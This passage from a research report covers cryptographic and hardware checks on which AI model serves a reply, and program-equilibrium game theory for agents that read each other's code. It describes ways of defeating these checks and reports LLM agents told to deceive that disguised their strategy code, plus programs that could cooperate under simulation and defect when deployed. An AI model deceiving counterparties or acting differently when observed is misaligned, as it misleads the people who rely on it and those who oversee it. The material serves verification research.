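The checker needs the weights, the complete prompt and a powerful GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) tested TOPLOC on LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Each check took 81 milliseconds but needed about 71 GB of GPU memory. TOPLOC caught 82.59% of the attacks in these tests. A similar method in *DiFR* (2025) can detect slight losses of precision from as little as one token (a word or part of a word).

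Rinberg and colleagues point out that matching activations show that the text is consistent with a run of the model, but not that the model wrote it. An employee of the seller could type "Your order has been cancelled", run the published model over that sentence, and send the buyer a matching fingerprint.

Baser and colleagues offer a check that takes less computation and needs no GPU on the buyer's side. The server first commits to its activations, much as a seller commits to files with a hash. The buyer's computer then chooses some layers, and the server must reveal values from them with proof that they match its commitment. The buyer's computer recalculates a few of these values from the published weights.

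On LLaMA2-13B, which took about 10 seconds to write a reply, the method added 98.6 milliseconds for the server (0.97%) and 12 milliseconds for the buyer (0.12%). It caught 96.02% of attacks. Most of its advantage over TOPLOC came from attacks that altered the prompt or added noise inside the model. The two did about equally well on the attacks TOPLOC's developers had designed. The method checks only a sample of the computation, and a trusted party must run a one-time setup and keep its secret values hidden.

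### Comparing outputs under a shared seed

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random. The computer's random draws all follow from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should write nearly the same text. Rinberg and colleagues use this as follows:

1. A gateway records every prompt, reply and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and code.
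2. A separate server picks some of these records at random and replays them.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely the genuine model would have been to produce that token with that seed.
4. If too many tokens look unlikely, people investigate.

The replay can't require an exact match. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on things like how many other requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference changes a token.

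Rinberg and colleagues designed the system to catch a hacked server that smuggles a company's model weights out inside ordinary replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The paper's abstract reports a false alarm rate below 1%, while the main text reports 0.01%.

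Any departure from the genuine model shows up in the same way, so the method can also detect a seller that swaps models. Rinberg and colleagues report that it can tell a model from a compressed 4-bit copy within 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For catching misconfigurations in general, *DiFR* recommends batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the result shows only whether something is wrong somewhere in the batch. If an order confirmation is 100 tokens long, the buyer would need 50 to 100 of them to fill one batch.

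Random replays are also more likely to catch a seller that alters many replies than one that alters a single reply. If an auditor replays 1% of replies, a seller that alters 300 has about a 95% chance of having at least one of them replayed, while a seller that alters one has a 1% chance.

The buyer should choose the seed, or take it from a source that neither side controls. If the genuine agent delivers in 90% of runs, a seller that could choose the seed would need about ten tries, on average, to find one with which the agent doesn't deliver, and that run would pass every check. The buyer also has to trust that the log is complete and that whoever replays it is honest.

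### Closed weights and zero-knowledge proofs

Neither kind of replay works for a customer of a closed model. Song notes that both need the weights and the full text the model received, and that comparing outputs also needs the seed. The customer normally has none of these. A signed receipt from the provider doesn't help, because it comes from the party the customer is trying to check. An auditor could hold the weights in confidence and run the replays, but the customer would have to trust the auditor.

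A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers, and a commitment to its private weights.
2. The user sends a prompt.
3. The provider returns a reply, with a proof that the declared architecture and the committed weights produce that reply from that prompt.
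4. The user's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The user has to trust the underlying mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not a chip manufacturer or an auditor.

The main drawback is how long the proof takes to make. In the comparison by Baser and colleagues, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove a LLaMA2-13B reply, though checking the proof took only about four seconds. The system caught every attack because its proof covers every operation.

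*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the job into a separate proof for each layer. A chain of hashes links the proofs so that each layer must start from the previous layer's output. Wang tested complete layers only at small sizes. From these tests, Wang projects that proving GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes one layer at a time, or about 2 minutes with 12 GPUs. The proofs would total about 83 KB. Wang rules out using the method in live conversation but suggests it for audits and high-stakes decisions, where people can wait a few minutes. The report's buyer could wait too, although the seller's agent would probably run on a model many times larger than GPT-2 Small.

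| Method | What the checker needs | Main cost | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The published measurement and the manufacturers' certificates | Some slowdown from protected memory | Chip manufacturers and their firmware |
| Comparing activations | Weights, full prompt and usually a large GPU | Another pass through the model | That the model wrote the text it processed |
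| Shared seed | Weights, full prompt, seed and a GPU | Replays, and thousands of tokens to catch subtle changes | The log, the choice of seed and whoever runs the replay |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the published commitment | Minutes of computing for each reply | The mathematics and the checking software |

### Proofs about a slightly different model

Most zero-knowledge systems work with whole numbers, but providers run their models on rounded decimals. So the proof is about an integer version of the model, which developers make for the purpose. Song argues that this version can diverge from the real one in long replies, or when two tokens are almost equally likely. If the model served to the buyer picks "will" and the integer version picks "can", everything after that word may differ too. An honest provider then can't prove the reply it sent. Proving is also slow. FlashProve,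 which Song considers the most efficient of these systems, takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt.

Song's own design leaves the model unchanged. The server records the values it computes while answering and commits to them. Afterwards it proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within rounding error. If at least half the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most (1/2)¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing the check.

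At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Song chose this threshold of one half to catch a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, which affects the whole reply. Somebody who wants to break a promise might need to change only "will" to "won't". Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require 2,073 samples across the system's three checks instead of 315, making proving about 6.6 times as much work, and the system could still miss a single changed word.

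Song, an independent researcher, reports that a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song also says they have not finished demonstrating that this version of the system keeps the provider's secrets hidden.

### Which weights the proof refers to

Gong and colleagues showed in July 2026 that when a provider commits to private weights, a valid proof about a large public architecture does not establish that a model of that size produced the reply. The provider chooses the weights, and the commitment doesn't reveal them to anyone else. The proof is correct, but it shows only that some committed weights produce the reply. The finding doesn't apply when the proof refers to public weights or to a known reference model.

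The report's buyer cares less about the model's size than about whether it delivers. The buyer needs a proof about the same weights that somebody tested. Those weights could be published, or private but examined by an auditor. They could even be weights nobody outside has seen, provided that every reply in the buyer's own tests came with a proof tied to the same commitment. The tests would then apply to the model that handles the order.

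### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's system for running AI requests on its servers puts attestation to work at a large scale. Some requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs need a larger model than the device can run. The device sends them to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 with a promise that nobody else, including Apple's own staff, can see the user's data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the device checks this before it sends anything:

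1. Apple records the measurement of every production version of the server software in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and Apple can't remove an entry without detection.
2. Each server will run only code that Apple has signed, and the same protection covers the model's files. A security chip called the Secure Enclave loads the list of approved code and prevents changes while the server is running.
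3. The server presents a signed measurement of its software.
4. The user's device looks for that measurement in the log. If it finds a match, it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.
5. The server answers the request and then deletes the data.

A server running unlisted software never receives a request it can read. Apple also tries to prevent attacks on particular users by hiding the sender's identity from the parts of the system that direct traffic, so they can't steer one person to a tampered server. A seller's agent would need similar protection, because the seller might otherwise run the genuine agent for inspectors and a different one for a chosen customer.

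*Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (Help Net Security, June 2026) reported that Apple was extending the system to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For the most sensitive components, attestation there relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one should not be enough to fake it.

Outsiders have examined several parts of the system. Apple commissioned an independent audit of its controls over how the servers are prepared for use. Researchers at Ohio State University found that attackers could steal and reuse the digital tokens that admit devices to the service, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026). That flaw affected who could use the servers, not what the servers were running.

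A genuine attestation can miss changes to anything it does not measure, as a security researcher's finding from August 2026 shows. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) describes how he altered a test server that still looked the same as a clean one in all the attestation fields he could inspect. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* explains that the attestation covered installed software but not files that had arrived by another route. Apple fixed the flaw and paid him $150,000, and there were no reports of an attack on real users.

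### Why the prompt has to be covered

At best, these methods prove that particular weights produced a particular reply to a particular input. That input includes the system prompt and any stored records, which the buyer doesn't see. If the proof covers the weights and the buyer's message but not the system prompt, the seller can use that prompt to tell the genuine model to work only on new orders and still produce a valid proof.

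Song's design therefore includes hidden prompts in the published commitment, so a new prompt requires a new commitment. The buyer still can't read the prompt but can tell that it hasn't changed since the tests.

Even if the prompt is fixed, the agent's records can change. Song's system does not verify that information the model gets from outside tools is true. The seller could give the agent a false record stating that the buyer had cancelled, and the proof would correctly show that the genuine model read the record and dropped the order. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover the code that selects the records, and the buyer would have to sign the cancellation.

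### Why today's proof doesn't cover tomorrow

An attestation that the buyer checks before paying doesn't prevent a secret revision overnight. The attestation is still genuine, but it describes an episode that has ended. The buyer learns of the change only when the next day's attestation shows a different measurement or fails to arrive.

Private Cloud Compute avoids this problem because the device checks the server before each request and can withhold its data. The report's buyer has nothing left to withhold after paying. Apple's log also doesn't prevent the software from changing, since Apple can add a new version at any time and devices will accept it. Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software itself for inspection, which would be too late for a report due tomorrow.

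If the buyer is to rely on tomorrow's episode, the terms of the sale need to name the permitted software now. The terms could specify a single measurement covering the weights, the prompt and the code that handles records, or they could allow new versions only if the buyer has approved them. Something outside the seller's control also has to enforce the restriction. For example, whoever holds the payment could release it only after receiving an attestation that shows the right measurement.

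Restricting the seller to one agent doesn't force the seller to run it. Leaving the permitted agent switched off would hurt the buyer as much as secretly replacing it with one that never delivers. However, a switched-off agent is easier to notice, and the seller would lose other business if the same deployment serves every customer. If the permitted agent has no reason to deliver, the proof will confirm only that the buyer is dealing with that agent.

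### Relying on a proof without technical skills

Before an iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it checks a measurement of the server's software. Most owners have never heard of such measurements, but they can rely on the check because experts are able to inspect the same software that serves everybody. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools it gives researchers for this, and AppleInsider's *apple offers private cloud compute up for a security probe* reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Owners still have to trust that capable people do look and that the phone performs the check properly. Because Apple makes both the phone and the server software, the check is less independent than one by somebody else's device.

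The buyer could use a payment app from a bank or marketplace that has no stake in the sale. Before the buyer pays, the app would check the seller's proof and show a plain result, such as "This is the agent that an independent laboratory tested last month. It delivered 90 of 100 orders." The buyer would need to trust the app and the laboratory, but would not need to understand hashes or zero-knowledge proofs. The app should also confirm that the terms require the seller to use the same software tomorrow.

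If the check fails, the app should refuse to pay instead of showing a warning. The Ohio State researchers assumed that the victims of their attack would click "Allow" when their Macs asked for permission, because people see such requests all the time.

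## Programs that read each other's code

Proof of which software is running doesn't help the buyer much if that software has no incentive to deliver. But an operator could submit software whose behaviour depends on the other side's code, so that cheating code gains nothing from an honest partner. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits J. V. Howard with introducing this idea in 1988, although a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee had already described the simplest such program.

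### Choosing a program instead of a move

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

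Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed what the players choose. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs all the programs. Each program can read the others as text before it outputs a move. Let Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) be player i's expected payoff when the players submit programs p₁ to pₙ. These programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program pᵢ′,

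Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ′, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ)

In other words, no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

The program game suits episodic agents because the reward for cooperating arrives in the same encounter. Submitting cheating code changes what the other program does now, so even an agent that gives the next round no weight (δ = 0) has reason to submit honest code. The threat of losing future trade would not deter such an agent.

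Once submitted, the program follows its rule, even where breaking the rule would bring a higher payoff. The first premise of the argument against an episodic agent's promises is that the agent does whatever brings the highest payoff in the current episode. That premise is false of the program, though it may still be true of whoever chose the program.

### CliqueBot

The simplest cooperative program, which later writers call CliqueBot, has one rule: if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

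Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects against it, and that player gets 1 if the program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Neither player gains by switching programs, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot compares the text of programs rather than their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the original will defect against a copy of itself with an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two companies write CliqueBot separately and one uses an extra space, both programs defect and both companies get 1.

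Looser text checks are easier to satisfy but also easier to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), Oesterheld, a game theorist, recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched the opposing code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the words they looked for and defected anyway.

### DupocBot and the apparent circle

A more robust program examines what the other program does. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduced a version with no limit on the length of the proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell,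 2022) studies the version with a limit, which a real computer could run.

DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This looks like an endless regress, in which case both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% said both would defect.

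In fact both cooperate. The explanation uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P short enough for DupocBot to find.
2. DupocBot would find it and, following its code, cooperate. P would then be true.
3. The proof system can confirm steps 1 and 2 by examining the code, without knowing whether such a proof exists. So it can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true".
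4. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove that sentence about P, it can also prove P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Step 3 depends on how DupocBot acts on a proof. A consistent system can't prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P, because that would amount to proving its own reliability. It can prove this here because DupocBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so finding a proof that both will cooperate leads both to do so.

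The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the regress with a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence is provable, the programs will cooperate". The system shows that a proof of this sentence would lead to a proof of cooperation, on which the programs would act. This argument therefore proves the sentence. Step 5 also requires the proof to fit within k characters. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and it guarantees cooperation once k is large enough.

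Two DupocBots form a program equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can't get 5, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, and 3 is the next best payoff. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot also cooperates with programs written differently from itself if it can prove they cooperate.

Critch and colleagues also describe a program that looks for a proof of a weaker claim, "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". When this program faces a copy of itself, both halves of the claim mean the same thing, so the claim is trivially true.

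The reasoning extends to programs that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. When two such programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 0.9.

### How practical is the proof search?

Trying every possible string of characters takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A seller could therefore send the proof along with its code. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer, but leave building them as an open problem.

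A more serious obstacle is that the other program may be too complicated to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as an example. DupocBot would defect against such a program even if that program always cooperated.

### Surprising outcomes and a machine-checked theory

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues show that two CupodBots defect against each other for large k, although one might expect them to cooperate more readily than two DupocBots. The argument is the same as for DupocBot, except that the outcome the programs try to prove, and so make self-fulfilling, is defection.

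The limit on proof length also matters. Against a program that always defects, CupodBot with a limit of ten characters cooperates and gets 0, because no proof that its opponent defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues could not settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively. A symmetry argument supports this conjecture, since the two programs are mirror images and so should make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't cooperate with a defector. But Critch and colleagues noted that the argument may not hold, because the proof checker inside each program might not treat the two moves alike.

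Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed this gap by specifying a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The symmetry argument then works, and the conjecture holds for every value of k. The result applies to their proof system and does not automatically extend to others.

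Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for programs with limited proof searches. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. The researchers supplied the statements and definitions. Lean checks the proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. The proofs establish how the programs would behave without anyone having to run the searches, which would take impractically long.

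The outcome of some pairings is unknown. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot the search fails, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the search fails, and whether that proof fits within DupocBot's length limit depends on an open question in logic. If it doesn't fit, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. An honest seller would therefore want code that is honest and easy to prove honest.

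### The simulation bot

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. The obvious rule is to copy the resulting move. This works if only one program uses the rule, but two programs that both use it would run each other forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed the problem with a small amount of randomness:

1. With probability ε, cooperate straight away.
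2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent, and copy its move.

When two such bots meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the probability of exactly n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε and the average number is 1/ε. With ε = 0.25, the average is four levels. The last level cooperates and every level above copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 3.

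To see whether cheating pays, suppose a player instead submits a program that cooperates with probability p. The bot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated run, so its chance of cooperating is

q = ε + (1 − ε)p

The bot copies a separate run, so its move is independent of the cheat's real move. The cheat's expected payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Substituting for q gives

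1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

Always cooperating (p = 1) gives 3 and always defecting (p = 0) gives 1 + 4ε. If always defecting were the only way to cheat, the bot would deter it whenever ε was at most 1/2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter than constant defection. The payoff is a concave function of p, the probability of cooperating, so always cooperating, which yields 3, is best exactly when the slope at p = 1 is zero or positive. That slope is 1 − 3ε, so ε must be at most 1/3. With ε = 0.4, a program that always defects gets only 2.6, but one that defects one time in six gets about 3.02, slightly more than one that always cooperates.

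The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives 2/3 for a game where the tempting payoff is 4 instead of 5. A lower ε leaves a larger margin against cheating but requires more computing. At ε = 0.01, a chain averages 100 levels.

Oesterheld compares the bot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Here the two players meet only once, but the levels of simulation stand in for earlier rounds, and 1 − ε corresponds to δ. Always defecting against tit for tat stops being better than cooperating when δ reaches 1/2, and the same is true against the bot when 1 − ε reaches 1/2.

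The calculation holds only if the other program cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter. A program that could tell them apart would cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real encounter and get a payoff of 5. In the model, the program cannot tell them apart because it receives the same input each time. A deployed agent might be able to, from differences in timing, network access or the data it receives.

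Simulation has a practical advantage over proof because it works on programs that nobody understands, as long as they can be run. It also lets differently designed programs cooperate. Suppose DupocBot meets the simulation bot. If DupocBot cooperates, the simulation bot will copy it, so the prediction of cooperation is again self-fulfilling and Löb's theorem applies. Oesterheld proves that these two cooperate with each other and with the program that looks for the weaker proof. CliqueBot defects against all three.

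He also includes a version of PrudentBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and is likely enough to defect against a program that always defects. Unlike DupocBot, it therefore defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. PrudentBot cooperates with the simulation bot only if its second requirement allows for that bot's occasional cooperation with defectors.

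### The folk theorem for program games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is only one game. To find out what programs can achieve in general, Tennenholtz defined each player's threat point as the most that player can secure when the others do their best to hold the player's payoff down:

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over player i's strategies of Uᵢ)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, vᵢ is 1, because a player facing certain defection can still defect.

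The folk theorem for program games states that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of strategies, with each player randomising independently, produces those payoffs and every player gets at least vᵢ. The proof extends CliqueBot by including in the shared program an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, every program plays its agreed strategy. If player i's text differs, the other programs hold player i to vᵢ.

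Programs can therefore enforce unfair agreements as well as fair ones. Suppose the shared program has the first player cooperate 60% of the time and the second player cooperate every time. The first gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, and the second gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second player still can't gain by submitting a different program, because any other program gets at most 1.

### Three or more players

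The folk theorem holds for any number of players, but its proof relies on programs having identical text. The simulation bot is less fragile, and Cooper and colleagues asked whether simulation could achieve the same range of agreements.

With three players, each bot has two others to simulate. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of runs tends to grow and the programs may never finish.

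Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion but can hide who cheated. In Cooper and colleagues' example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 points to every player, or defect, which gives 8 points to the defector alone. Player 1 can transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. If everybody cooperates, each player gets 6 points.

If player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 after player 1's penalty, which is still more than 6. Its payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 also defects in response. So an honest player 3 sometimes has to defect to punish player 2. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2, so it doesn't know whom to penalise.

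Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how many earlier rounds each program simulates. When a program runs the others, it removes numbers from the start of the sequence so that they simulate fewer rounds than it does. The process must therefore end, and each program receives a history showing who defected first. With the shared sequence, simulation can support any achievable payoffs that leave every player strictly above the threat point.

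Without shared random numbers, a different version of their program can still get all three players to cooperate in this example. But Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program of the kind they consider can then match the full folk theorem. Researchers don't yet know which agreements remain possible.

### From the model to the report sale

The report sale is simpler than the Prisoner's Dilemma in that only the buyer needs to read code. The seller acts second and can see whether the buyer has paid. The buyer's program could pay 60 if the seller's code delivers every paid order, and otherwise keep the money. The seller then gets 20 if it submits such code and nothing if it submits any other code. An episodic seller that counts both the payment of 60 and the cost of 40 when it chooses its code would submit code that delivers.

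This conclusion holds only if the code the buyer reads is the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's model it always is, because one computer receives the files, compares them and runs them. In a real sale, the parties would have to trust whoever operated that computer, or use attestation to check what it ran. Tennenholtz also notes that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out their moves. If a program outputs "deliver", somebody or something still has to write the report and send it.

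The code must also stay the same after the buyer has read it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who can swap in a defecting program after the other has read the code gets 5 instead of 3. Duclaux and colleagues generalise this result to agents that see only part of each other's code. Suppose both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. Then program equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

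A secret revision therefore undoes everything the buyer gained by reading the code, whether the buyer used CliqueBot, a proof or a simulation. The designs treat honest updates differently, however. If the seller corrects a typing error before the buyer's program reads the code, CliqueBot rejects the new version, while the other designs can still accept it if it behaves the same way.

Finally, the players have to settle on one equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against such a program. Talking beforehand can help, because once two players have agreed to submit the same CliqueBot, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so each can believe the other even if the agreement isn't binding. Talking is less useful for deciding how to share the gains. If one player can commit first to the program that gives payoffs of 3.8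 and 1.8, the other does better by copying it than by refusing.

Duclaux and colleagues looked at which equilibria might emerge without agreement, using eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found 21 basic equilibria in three groups. One group always leads to mutual cooperation and another to mutual defection. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both sides cooperate 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

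They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% did. These simulations treated the undecided proof searches as failures. If those searches succeed instead, 95.9% of the eight-program populations end in full cooperation. The results suggest that cooperative code could spread in a market where many agents meet and operators copy what works. A buyer and seller who deal only once don't have time for this and would have to agree on their programs before the sale.

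## Code transparency when the agents are language models

The programs in those proofs are a few lines long, and every line has a definite meaning. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can currently prove from them that it will deliver a report. The other side can still inspect a short program that the model writes to act for it, or a prose statement of the agent's strategy that the operator provides for another model to interpret. If the weights themselves serve as the program, the other side has to rely on partial information, such as test results or a measure of how similar two agents are.

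### Predicting behaviour from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read a program and predict what it will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran every strategy to find the right answer.

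The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with random strings, so it was mostly following the code's logic. Weaker models improved when asked to reason step by step, with Mistral Small rising from 40.2% to 79.7%. All the models were less accurate on strategies that act partly at random.

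Whether 85% accuracy is good enough for the report's buyer depends on how many sellers are honest. Suppose a model judges both honest and dishonest code correctly 85% of the time. If half of all sellers' programs deliver, a program that the model approves has a 0.85 chance of delivering. If only one in five delivers, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15) ≈ 0.59

which is just below the 0.6 the buyer needs. Accuracy might also be lower in a real sale, because the test used published strategies rather than code written to mislead a reader.

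### Ten rounds of exchanging programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each agent planned a strategy in prose and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played a ten-move match, during which they could read each other's current code. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far.

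One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

The agents had different aims. Selfish agents tried only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents tried to do so without deception or exploitation, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped.

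Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all scored best when paired with a cooperative agent. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately, and deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied with the pairing.

The agents' aims affected the code they wrote. By GPT-4o's classification, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents most often tried to exploit weaknesses, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead. Programs became simpler over time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they settled on variants of tit for tat, but generally became more complex in the Coin Game.

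One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its code look like a simple rule for chasing the nearest coin. The plan included a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program had neither, but it did disguise the prediction with bland function names. A careful reader could still find the prediction, because the code had to include the steps the program carried out.

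The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, they read it much less and relied on how the opponent had played. A customer making a single purchase has no such history and would have to rely on the code alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the types of agent that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, selfish agents always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. Readable code therefore did not reliably favour honest agents, at least with this one model in these two games.

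### Strategies written in prose

Earlier tournaments showed how hard it is to write a program that analyses other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 where every program received its opponent's source code. Programs that tried to analyse the code did so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. A tournament the following year gave entrants a safe, built-in way to simulate opponents instead.

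Glass argues that a practical entrant today would ask an AI model to summarise the opponent's code and act on the summary, so players might as well publish descriptions of their strategies. In Glass's game, each strategy is a short prose document that everyone can read. One player, the dictator, has 60 and either shares it equally or takes it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

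An amount v is worth ln(1 + v) to a player, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives both players ln 31, or about 3.43. Taking gives the dictator ln 61, or about 4.11, and the recipient nothing. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about five times as much.

Nine strategies each played dictator against all nine, including themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the interpreter. These five show the pattern:

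| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those that share unconditionally | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. The strategies that shared conditionally did better than both Selfish and Generous. The coalition takes from Generous for encouraging takers, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. The coalition and Chivalry therefore took from each other, although both were written to reward cooperation.

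The interpreter also had to settle questions that the documents left open. For example, when two Mirrors meet, their rule is consistent with either both sharing or both taking. They cooperated because Claude Opus 4.6 read their strategy as friendly, whereas DupocBot's cooperation with itself follows from a theorem.

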